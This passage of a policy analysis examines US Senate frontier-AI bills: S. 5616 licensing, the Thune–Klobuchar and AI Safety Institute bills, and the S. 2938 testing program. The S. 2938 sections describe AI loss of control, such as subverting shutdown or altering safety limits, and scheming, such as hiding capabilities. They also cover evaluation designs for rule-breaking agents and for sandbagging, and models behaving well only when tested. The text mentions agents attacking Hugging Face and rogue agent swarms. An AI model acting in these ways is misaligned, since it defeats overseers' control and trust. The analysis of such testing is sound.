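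S. 5616 would let a company release a model without a license unless the government blocked it, whereas the 2024 framework would have barred release until the government approved it. The sponsors also dropped the framework's tiers of release and its requirement that companies give notice before training a model. During development, though, a company would have to follow the office's standards for *red-teaming*, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It would also have to report on how it was meeting both sets of standards.

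The third condition requires that a covered model "is accessible to users in the United States", but a model still in training has no outside users. A developer could therefore argue that its model was not covered until release, even though the red-teaming standards were supposed to apply from the moment the developer started choosing data. The sponsors clearly did not intend that reading, and they could have prevented it by adding "or will be" after "is".

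### One model through the procedure

Suppose an American company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold, and sell access to it. It uses a data center that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, the capacity at which the bill would require the owner to report the site's location to the office. Training would take about 35 days at full theoretical speed, but real runs are slower, and at a third of that speed it would take about 104 days. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to run identity checks only on foreign customers, so they would not have to vet this company.

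The company trains the model under the red-teaming standards and then runs an evaluation that the office designed. The test measures how much the model adds to the *baseline risk*, meaning what a person could do to create one of the five kinds of threat without a covered model. The company sends the results with a written notice, which the office accepts on 1 March.

The office then chooses whether to review the model. If it does, it has 90 days, until 29 May, to assess the results and decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and five more days to tell the company. Suppose the office finds that the model gives too much help with nerve agents, and the under secretary prohibits the release. The office must explain why. The company improves its safeguards and asks for another review on 1 July, which the office must finish by 28 September, almost seven months after it accepted the original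 notice. The company could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide.

A company that ignored the prohibition would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released the model could go to prison for up to ten years. The fine alone, at most $365 million a year, might not deter a very rich company, but executives would probably take the prison term seriously. The fine would also apply to breaches of the bill's other requirements, such as failing to submit an evaluation.

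However, the bill does not clearly require the company to wait while the office decides. It requires an evaluation and a notice, and forbids the release of a model that the under secretary "has" prohibited. If the company sent its notice on 1 March and released the model on 2 March, the office would be left to prohibit a model already on sale. A ban at that point would achieve very little for a model that people can download. The Commerce Department could probably close this gap by regulation, because the bill allows it to set timelines, but a waiting period is important enough to this kind of review that it belongs in the statute.

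### Two weeks before the end of the Congress

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no later action. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after the bill's introduction. Romney, the lead sponsor, had not run for another term and left the Senate that day.

The sponsors could not have expected to pass the bill over the Christmas holidays. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. A published text is of some use for that, because other senators can copy it and companies can say what they dislike. But the sponsors had taken eight months to turn their framework into a bill, so Romney had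 little time to push it before he left the Senate.

The bill's prospects were also worse in the next Congress, where Republicans held the majority. A Republican lead sponsor would have been especially useful, and Moran was the only Republican left in the group. Cruz, who had blocked S. 1993 a year earlier, became chair of the Commerce Committee, so any senator who reintroduced S. 5616 would have had to persuade him to schedule a markup.

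### The case for licensing

The best argument for licensing is that some harms are too large for lawsuits to remedy. The payroll firm in the liability example could be fully compensated with $3 million. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no company could pay the damages, and money could not compensate the people who died. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less if it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. In these cases, the government needs some way to act before the model is released.

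Timing matters most for models that developers let people download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. S. 5616 explicitly covers the release of downloadable models, but the choice it states for the under secretary is whether to prohibit release. The 2024 framework handled these models better, because its tiers would have let the government approve a risky model for vetted customers while refusing to allow downloads.

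Licensing also gives the government leverage that a fine does not. Graham said in the hearing that a company has more reason to behave well if it could lose its license and go out of business. S. 5616 has no license to revoke. If users found a way around a model's safeguards after the office had approved it, the office could not use the bill's review procedure to withdraw the model. Marcus had asked for an agency that could recall products after release.

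### The case against it

Even some supporters of licensing worried that it could protect incumbents. Marcus warned that rules could look tough while doing little except keep out small companies, because only big ones could afford to comply. Altman's request to the Senate for a licensing agency naturally raises suspicion, since he heads a leading AI company, but he did say that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that startups and open-source developers should have more room. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about concentration in the industry, Altman saw some benefit in having few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch, though the companies themselves would benefit more.

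The 10²⁶ threshold was supposed to answer this objection, since a startup cannot afford a training run that large. But S. 5616 also counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (gives it extra training for a particular job) as a developer. Two people who adapted a large downloadable model to answer tax questions and sold access to it would arguably have to run the same weapons evaluation as the company that built the original. The sponsors wrote in the bill that new requirements should not bar new entrants, so they would probably have welcomed an exemption for minor changes.

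Licensing depends on officials being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Under S. 5616, the company would run the test and submit the results. The office could ask for more material, but the bill does not explicitly give it the right to test the model itself. The test would compare the model with what people can do without a covered model, and that baseline would include help from smaller models. As smaller models improved, a large model would add less to the baseline and become easier to approve, even if it was just as dangerous. This has some logic, since banning one model achieves little when others offer the same help, but the office could end up approving models because smaller ones had become more dangerous.

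The last objection is delay. Altman told the Senate that regulation could slow American companies enough for China or another country to overtake them, and 90 days is a long time in an industry where companies release new models every few months. But he also testified that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, though no law required it, so a 90-day review is not obviously unreasonable. The bill would add the 90 days after the company's own evaluation, but an office that worked with the developer during testing might need less time. The government has since tried a lighter version. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two members of Congress, describes an executive order by President Trump that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Because the review is voluntary,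 a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

Competition with China is a weaker argument against S. 5616 than against some other proposals, because the bill would cover any large model that Americans can use, wherever its developer is based. The Justice Department could enforce the bill against a foreign company that sells to American customers, but it could do little about one that posts its model online for anyone to download.

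### Compute thresholds since 2024

The sponsors took the figure of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models trained with more computation than that. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The law puts its heavier duties on frontier developers that also have large revenues.

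A company can use the 10²⁶-operation threshold to work out before training whether the law will apply, but the threshold has proved less reliable as a measure of danger. In January 2025, a month after Romney introduced S. 5616, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training R1 took only a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would have allowed its sale in the United States without an evaluation.

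Altman said in 2023 that the threshold might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it do more computation for each question, but S. 5616 counts only the computation used in training. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones and the smaller companies that the sponsors wanted to leave alone.

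Romney's group expected the threshold to become outdated. Their framework called for the government to reevaluate it regularly, and S. 5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. But Congress would have had to pass another law to adopt them.

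## Reported but never called up: the Thune–Klobuchar bill and the Future of AI Innovation Act

Two Senate bills, both milder than S. 5616, had much more time than it did to reach a vote. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, on 15 November 2023. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 4178, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, on 18 April 2024. Cantwell's committee approved both in July 2024, so they got further than S. 1993, S. 5616 or the AI LEAD Act, but the full Senate never voted on either.

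### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

S. 3312 has no threshold for computation or revenue. Thune and Klobuchar, with three more senators from each party, sorted AI systems by what people use them for. The version that the committee reported, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), has two tiers:

- *High-impact* systems make decisions, or largely replace human judgment, about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance.
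- *Critical-impact* systems make or help make decisions about collecting biometric data (such as face scans) without consent, running critical infrastructure such as power grids, or criminal justice.

A system belongs to either tier only if its use also poses a significant risk to safety or violates people's legal rights. Systems used only by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

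The committee broadened the meaning of "significant risk". In the original bill, the term meant a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-lasting risk. In the reported version, severe harm is enough even if it is improbable. A one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI system would black out a region could meet the reported definition but probably not the original one.

Most of the duties would fall on the deployer, the organization that puts a system to use. The deployer of a high-impact system would send the Commerce Department a transparency report before using the system and every year afterwards. The report would cover the system's purpose, its expected costs and benefits, and how the organization finds, measures and responds to risks. Deployers would not have to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, which could let them leave a good deal out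 of their reports.

A critical-impact system would need a full risk assessment at least 30 days before release, and another at least every two years. The deployer would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to report on it, so a company that finished 30 days before launch could send its report as late as 60 days after launch. The Secretary of Commerce could ask for more information but could not block a release because of the report's contents, whereas S. 5616 would have let officials prohibit a release after a review.

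The Commerce Department would also write standards for testing critical-impact systems, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from universities, AI companies, consumer groups, labor unions and elsewhere. Companies would certify for themselves that they met the standards, according to the law firm DLA Piper. American car makers already certify their cars this way. Self-certification avoids the queue a licensing office might create, but it relies on officials to catch false certificates later.

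The department would have had a year to plan the certification program and could not have issued a standard before submitting the plan. Each standard would normally have taken effect six months to a year after the department issued it, so if the plan took the full year, the first standard would not have bound anyone until about 18 months after the bill became law. The transparency reports would not have depended on those standards. If a deployer failed to file one, the department would have ordered it to do so and could have taken enforcement action after 15 days.

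### How far it reaches frontier models

A private electricity company that used a frontier model to help run its part of the grid would probably have to assess the risks and report to the Commerce Department. The model's developer would have to give the company the information it needed, including an overview of the training data and the model's known or foreseeable capabilities, limits and risks, but would not have to send any of this to the government. A city-owned electricity company would not even have to do the assessment, because the requirement applies only to nongovernmental organizations.

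If the same developer sold the same model as a general chatbot, and a user asked it for help with a nerve agent, the bill's two tiers would not cover the chatbot, because nobody would have deployed it to make decisions about loans, power grids or criminal trials. The bill would not have helped the payroll firm in the liability example either, or required OpenAI to do anything before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The provision closest to frontier risk would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, develop methods to detect and mitigate "anomalous behavior" in AI systems. This research would have been useful, but developers would not have had to apply it.

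Thune presented the bill as a way to set "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers and "limit government intervention", not as a response to catastrophic risk (Sen. John Thune's office, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). S. 3312 matters to the history of frontier legislation mostly because he and Klobuchar built on it in their 2026 talks, and because even a bill this mild did not get a floor vote.

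### A law for the AI Safety Institute

S. 4178 dealt more directly with frontier AI, though it would have imposed even fewer duties. It concerned the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST after Biden's October 2023 executive order. No statute required the institute to exist, so a later administration could close it, rename it or give it different work without asking Congress. Trump's campaign platform promised to repeal Biden's order, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

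The reported text required the director to establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute within 90 days. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It would test systems using information that was public or that companies chose to share, support red-teaming, publish security guidance and work with allied governments on testing standards. A consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups would advise it at least four times a year.

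Under Section 102, the part of the bill most relevant to dangerous capabilities, NIST and the Energy Department would run a testing program with the national laboratories, using classified facilities if necessary. The program would give priority to security vulnerabilities, including those related to "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Makers of large general-purpose models could submit them for testing. The program would end after seven years.

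All of this depended on the companies' consent. The bill gave the institute no new enforcement power, so it could do nothing if a developer refused to submit its model. To encourage cooperation, the sponsors exempted material that a company marked as confidential from public records requests, and allowed the institute to share results only after combining them and removing identifying details. Those terms would have protected companies' secrets, but the public might never have learned that a particular model had done badly.

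OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill before the markup, according to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, and more than 45 technology organizations signed a letter urging its passage (Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*). A company that already tests its models has little to lose from a voluntary standard and may gain a government partner that customers trust. The sponsors listed in U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) are four Democrats (including Schumer, the majority leader), four Republicans and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent.

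### The House version

In the House, California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Like S. 4178, it would have established the institute in law, but under a different name, and the bill's title omitted the word "safety". The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared the two bills clause by clause in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It found that H.R. 9497 made the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology responsible for setting up the institute, whereas S. 4178 assigned the job to "the Director" without specifying which one. Elsewhere in S. 4178, "Director" means the head of the National Science Foundation. The sponsors clearly meant the director of NIST, who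 is also the under secretary, so the chambers could easily have settled this difference.

Neither bill included dedicated funding. The institute was operating on $10 million that Congress had provided in March 2024. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House's AI task force, told NOTUS that a bill without more money was "just noise". He was too dismissive, because a statute, unlike the $10 million, would have protected the institute from being closed by a new administration. But Congress decides an agency's existence and its budget separately, and without money for staff, even a permanent institute could not test many models.

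### The markup of 31 July 2024

The Commerce Committee had pulled S. 4178 from a markup in May, according to DLA Piper (2024). Before the July meeting, Cruz filed dozens of amendments. Axios (2024) described one that would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on AI rules based on Biden's order or on his administration's AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles. The amendment had no cosponsors.

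Cruz's opening remarks went beyond the text of the bills. He accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating the dangers of their products so that the government would regulate the industry to their advantage, called existential dangers "all theoretical", and warned that China was happy to let Congress handicap American companies. The companies' endorsements made his accusation plausible, since an incumbent might well want to help write the standards. But voluntary standards are a poor way to shut out competitors, who could ignore them.

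This table combines reports from Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) and Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024).

| Cruz's amendment | Result |
|---|---|
| Rescind Biden's executive order on AI | Failed 14–12, along party lines |
| Require Congress to approve international AI agreements | Failed; Young was the only Republican against |
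| Remove environmental impact assessments from S. 4178 | Failed |
| Limit S. 3312 to uses such as critical infrastructure and national security | Failed |
| Stop agencies from promoting "equitable" AI design | Passed by voice vote |
| Keep people with ties to big technology companies out of AI policymaking | Passed |

Cantwell objected that Biden's order was not "in any of the legislation before us today". She was right about the text, but Cruz had a point too, because the institute came out of that order and S. 4178 would have preserved the institute even if the order were repealed. Cruz also argued that international agreements would let officials import European rules indirectly. S. 4178 did direct the institute to work with foreign counterparts on testing standards, though Cantwell replied that such agreements were nonbinding.

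Republicans who had sponsored the two AI bills sided with Cruz in the party-line vote on the order, so they wanted the institute but not the rest of Biden's policy. That position was easy to hold in July, while Biden was president, but harder after November, when they had to decide whether to save part of his policy before a Republican president took office.

One of the amendments that passed would have told the president to stop agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", or that developers should check whether their systems harm some groups more than others. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, wrote that the amendment gutted Biden's executive order as well as Cantwell's bill. A committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted it to avoid delay and because there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation"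 later, according to IT Brew (2024). Accepting the amendment got the bill out of committee, but Democrats would want to remove the language on the floor, and some Republicans might not vote for the bill without it.

The committee then approved both bills by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024)). In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the clerk does not record names, so the number of opponents is unknown. The only AI bill that day with a recorded vote on approval was the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data and which the committee approved 19–7. Seven of the 26 senators voting opposed a research program, so some senators probably opposed the other two bills as well.

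### 140 days to reach the calendar

The same day, the office of John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had cosponsored both bills, announced that seven of his bills would "now head to the Senate floor for a full vote" (*Hickenlooper AI Bill & Six Other Hick Bills Pass Senate Committee*, 2024). Schumer told the Senate the next day that it was making important progress (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*). Axios (2024) expected floor action in September.

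But the committee had only ordered the bills reported, and Cantwell did not file them with the Senate until 18 December, 140 days later. S. 3312 became number 723 on the calendar and S. 4178 number 725 (The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*). The Congress had 16 days left, including Christmas and New Year.

The delay was probably not the main obstacle. Cantwell could have filed the bills within weeks if Schumer had planned a vote, and the Senate could have discharged them from committee if no senator objected. The negotiators also wanted to put AI provisions into a larger package, which does not require a bill to be on the calendar. But the delay does make it harder to blame Schumer alone, since for most of the autumn neither bill was on the calendar for him to call up.

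### The failed year-end package

In October, congressional leaders were considering an AI package for the lame-duck session that would support research and promote guidelines for using AI (Bloomberg Law, *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom*, 2024). Schumer was negotiating with Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson. Axios (2024) named S. 4178 among the research bills under discussion and suggested on election day that Schumer might put his own package on the Senate floor if the talks failed.

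The election allowed Republicans to wait two months and negotiate from a stronger position. Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left in the year and expected Democrats to use them mainly to confirm judges. That made the annual defense bill the only realistic way to pass AI legislation, since leaders could postpone even the spending bills.

Supporters of the institute remained hopeful for a while. In October, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and others wrote to Congress, asking it to establish the institute in law before the end of the year. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had worked on Schumer's roadmap, signed on to S. 4178 during the lame-duck session. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would move.

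The defense bill that negotiators published on 7 December contained few AI provisions, and the Johnson–Schumer deal had not materialized (Axios (2024)). Cruz and a few other Republican senators had objected to including the AI bills. According to Axios (2024), Cruz saw them as an extension of Biden and the Democrats' regulatory approach. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) that some Republicans also thought the institute's remit was too broad. He had predicted in November that lawmakers might wait for the next Congress.

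In a Senate floor speech on 10 December, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed committees should try to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that after the election "Senate Republicans chose to walk away". He thanked Young and Rounds, and urged the Senate not to let a "handful" of Republicans stop the legislation. These two explanations do not fit together well, because Schumer had no route to 60 votes if Republicans as a group had walked away, but could have beaten a handful of objectors by filing for cloture.

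Schumer may have been closer to 60 votes than the outcome suggests. Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats and S. 4178 had four Republican sponsors, so it would have had 55 votes if all of them supported it. Three other Republicans, Thune, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, had sponsored S. 3312, and their support would have raised the total to 58. But Thune was about to become majority leader and had little reason to help Schumer use up the last weeks of the session.

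A cloture vote would have shown how many Republicans objected, but Schumer did not hold one. In the same speech, he said that the Senate would continue confirming nominations and that he had moved the night before to end debate on two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board. Even if AI was a priority for Schumer, putting nominations first made sense because Democrats were about to lose power. If they left a judgeship or board seat empty, Trump could fill it, whereas an AI bill with Republican sponsors could come back in January.

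Young also expected to try again. He told Axios that nobody had ever offered a "substantive objection" to his bill, and that he would be happy to "call it something else" if that helped. But Cruz had offered several objections, mostly to Biden's order and the people who wrote it. Young's offer to change the name suggests that he, too, thought the disagreement was largely about whose policy the institute was.

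On 17 December 2024, Thune described the Senate's agenda for 2025. The summary from Sen. John Thune's office (2024) listed nominations, border security, tax cuts, spending bills and a farm bill as priorities, but not AI. A month earlier, ARI had welcomed his election as leader and predicted "big developments in AI policymaking" in 2025 because he had written an AI bill himself. But as leader, he had to choose among the priorities of more than 50 Republicans and a president who wanted fewer AI rules.

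The last chance was the stopgap spending bill that leaders published that same evening. It left out the bills to regulate AI (Axios (2024)), and House Republicans abandoned it two days later after Trump demanded a smaller one (The Washington Times (2024)). Even if it had included S. 4178, that part would probably have been cut. Congress did pass the defense bill, whose AI provisions mostly set up military pilot programs. The law firm Mintz (2024) called them the first AI provisions the 118th Congress had passed, and probably the last.

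A few determined opponents were able to stop S. 4178 because its supporters had higher priorities and Republicans expected better terms if they waited. Industry opposition cannot explain the bill's failure, because many of the technology companies that had fought Hawley's liability bill lobbied for this one, which had sponsors in both parties and imposed almost no requirements.

### What became of the institute

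The institute stayed open without a statute after the repeal of Biden's order. In 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) attributes the change to the administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth. S. 4178 specified the institute's name, so if the bill had passed, Lutnick could not have dropped "safety" from the name without Congress.

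The center's work changed less than its new name might suggest. It is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact for AI testing and joint research, which is close to what Cantwell and Young intended. On 26 February 2026, they reintroduced their bill to authorize CAISI under its new name. The bill would have the center develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry and, like the earlier version, would create testing programs with the national laboratories. It had not reached a floor vote by 4 December 2026, so the center still depended on the support of whoever ran the Commerce Department.

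Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee throughout this second attempt. In November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack, he said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to an Associated Press story published by WFTV. He had called such dangers theoretical in 2024. Hickenlooper, who had once announced that his bills were heading for a full vote, told the AP, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

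## Mandatory testing: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, the same day that Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. S. 2938 would forbid developers to release a frontier model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program, whereas Cantwell and Young wanted the government to test only the models that companies chose to submit. The bill leaves out the license that Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed in 2023.

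### Taking part without having to pass

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as S. 5616. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, perhaps one based on capability, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This requirement would stop a secretary from unilaterally extending the law to small companies, but it would also leave efficient models like DeepSeek's R1 outside the law until Congress acted.

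A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. The word "substantially" would probably exclude the two people who adapted a large model to answer tax questions. S. 5616 would arguably have covered them.

Each developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the department the materials it needs for testing, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and design details. The weights are the most sensitive because anyone who has them can run the model without paying the developer or keeping its safeguards. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both duties, and deployment includes selling access to a model or posting it for anyone to download. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. S. 5616 set the same amount as the maximum fine but also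 allowed prison sentences, which S. 2938 does not.

S. 2938 would require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, and the department could not block a release because of a bad result. Some press coverage nonetheless described the bill as an approval scheme. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the fine as a penalty for running a model "without government clearance", which the bill does not require.

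If the bill became law on 1 March, the department would have 90 days, until 30 May, to set up the program. The ban on deployment has no start date, so it would apply from 1 March, before the program existed. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for failing to take part during that gap, but a sentence delaying the ban would have removed the doubt.

By July the program is running, and the company from the licensing example wants to release its model. It hands over the weights, and the testers find that the model gives too much help with nerve agents. They send the company a formal report on the risks and recommend safeguards. The company could release the model immediately without adopting them.

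Whether a company could release a model before the testers had finished would depend on the word "participate", which the bill does not define. If handing over the materials is enough, the company could release it. If the company has to see the tests through, the department could delay the release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. Under that reading, the bill could delay a model for longer than S. 5616, which required a license but gave officials 90 days.

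### What the tests would look for

The program would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers an incident that involves any of the following:

- Loss of control, which includes a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism, changes its safety limits without permission, or pursues goals its designers did not intend.
- A risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another enemy of the US government will turn the system into a weapon.
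- A threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure.
- A significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".
- Scheming, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.
- An attempt to carry out any of these.

The bill's definition of loss of control also includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". That wording would cover both a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French and an agent that breaks into another company's computers. Every model would show some loss of control under this definition, so a count of incidents would mean little unless the testers decided which failures were serious.

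The department would also have to design the tests, because the bill specifies how difficult they must be more than what they must cover. Testers would have to try to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, using *jailbreaking* techniques at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. Their red teams would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the department would arrange assessments by independent third parties.

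To look for loss of control, testers could put an AI agent in a simulated company network, forbid it to access one server, and give it a task that is easier to complete by using that server. They could run the test several hundred times and count how often the agent breaks the rule. To look for scheming, they could check whether a model does worse on a test of dangerous skills after reading that a high score will delay its release. They could also safely test whether a model can attack infrastructure by using a replica of a power plant's control system.

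Tests like these can reveal misbehavior but cannot rule it out. A model might recognize the simulation and behave well only there, or users might use it in ways nobody tested. Daniel Ho of Stanford University made the general point in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". He wanted lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after release. S. 2938 defines an adverse incident in detail but uses the definition only to guide testing, and it would not require developers to report incidents their models cause.

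Harm to labor markets is even harder to test for. An evaluation can show that a model does an accountant's work well, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs depends on the model's price, employers' decisions and what competing models can do. The bill also joins civil liberties, competition and labor markets with "and", so on a strict reading, it would cover only a system that eroded all three.

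The department would send the results to the developers and a summary to Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, it would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, with options for standards, certification, licensing and monitoring computing hardware. It would update the recommendation at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Blumenthal said the bill would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit" from AI, but it does not require the department to publish anything, and much of the testing would be classified.

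The department would also have to advise Congress on "artificial superintelligence", the bill's term for AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. If such a system seemed likely, the department would draft options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization", meaning government ownership. Biometric Update calls this perhaps the bill's most controversial clause. The clause would not let the government take over any company unless Congress passed another law.

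### Fourteen months without a markup

The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, on which Hawley does not sit. Its compulsory testing program conflicted with Cruz's push for lighter AI regulation. In the weeks around the bill's introduction, he was promoting his own "sandbox" proposal, which would let AI companies get relief from federal rules, and he strongly supported the Trump administration's plan to remove "onerous regulation", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

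In copies from March and June 2026, two bill trackers, BillTrack50 and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, still listed the referral to Commerce as the bill's last action. One tracker lists a Homeland Security hearing, but the official text does not refer the bill to that committee. The entry may be a mistake, because Hawley sits on that committee and talked about AI at one of its subcommittee hearings on 30 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes him arguing there for a new liability bill and does not mention S. 2938.

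The bill gained one cosponsor in its first nine months. AIP's tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed only a Democrat, Blumenthal. By June 2026, LegisLetter also listed a Republican from Tennessee and counted one cosponsor on the Commerce Committee. The Republican is probably Marsha Blackburn, the only Tennessee senator on the committee. LegisLetter shows no House companion (an identical bill introduced in the House), though the House could have taken up the Senate bill without one.

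In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the threat to the country's cyber infrastructure. But Senate Majority Leader Thune was working on a different bill with Klobuchar, and House Speaker Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

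Neither chamber had voted on S. 2938 by 4 December 2026, and there is no sign that the Commerce Committee marked it up. The bill had only three supporters in the Senate, so leaders had little reason to overrule the committee's chair.

### Objections to the bill

Critics and supporters largely agree that S. 2938 would lead to regulation. In *Review*, a post on his chemical security blog, Coyle (2025) notes that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate AI companies. But he thinks the duty to hand over information, backed by heavy fines, makes the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into a real one. He adds that nothing in the text forbids the department to regulate.

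That last point is weak, because an agency generally needs Congress to grant it a power, and the lack of a ban is not enough. His prediction is more convincing. The bill orders the department to recommend standards and licensing rules, and the officials who wrote those recommendations would probably expect to administer them. MIRI, which supports the bill, considers this a strength. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes the program as a possible start to "an iterative process of government oversight" and praises the precedent of imposing even small costs on AI development. The sponsors answer in the bill's statement of purpose that testing first would let Congress base any regulation on evidence.

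Coyle also objects that the bill does not limit how the department may share what it learns, including through public records requests. Existing law exempts trade secrets and classified material from those requests, so a rival could not get a model's weights that way. Theft is a bigger worry, because the department would hold copies of the industry's most valuable files and the bill sets no security standard for them. S. 5616 included rules for how companies must protect their weights, and S. 2938 should have included similar rules for the government.

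Another problem is that S. 2938 provides no funding, although the department would have 90 days to assemble red teams that could match sophisticated attackers. People with those skills are expensive, and AI companies want to hire them too. S. 5616, by contrast, would have authorized $50 million for its review office. The department could use its existing laboratories and staff, but it would have to take them from other work. It could ask for more funding in its yearly recommendations, so the program might go through its first year without its own budget.

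Biometric Update reports mixed views on whether the Energy Department is the right agency. The department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its laboratories have long experience in national security research. Civil liberties groups and companies may still ask why an energy agency should do this work instead of an independent commission. The department designs nuclear weapons and knows how to keep secrets, so it is well placed to test whether a model could help someone build a bomb, but it has no similar expertise in competition, privacy or wages. A bill limited to weapons, infrastructure and loss of control would have suited it better.

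MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reports that ARI welcomed the bill as a show of bipartisan support for "rules of the road". MIRI also supported the bill but thought it did too little. It objected that the bill would not require disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses it internally, and that it included no plan for superintelligence built in other countries.

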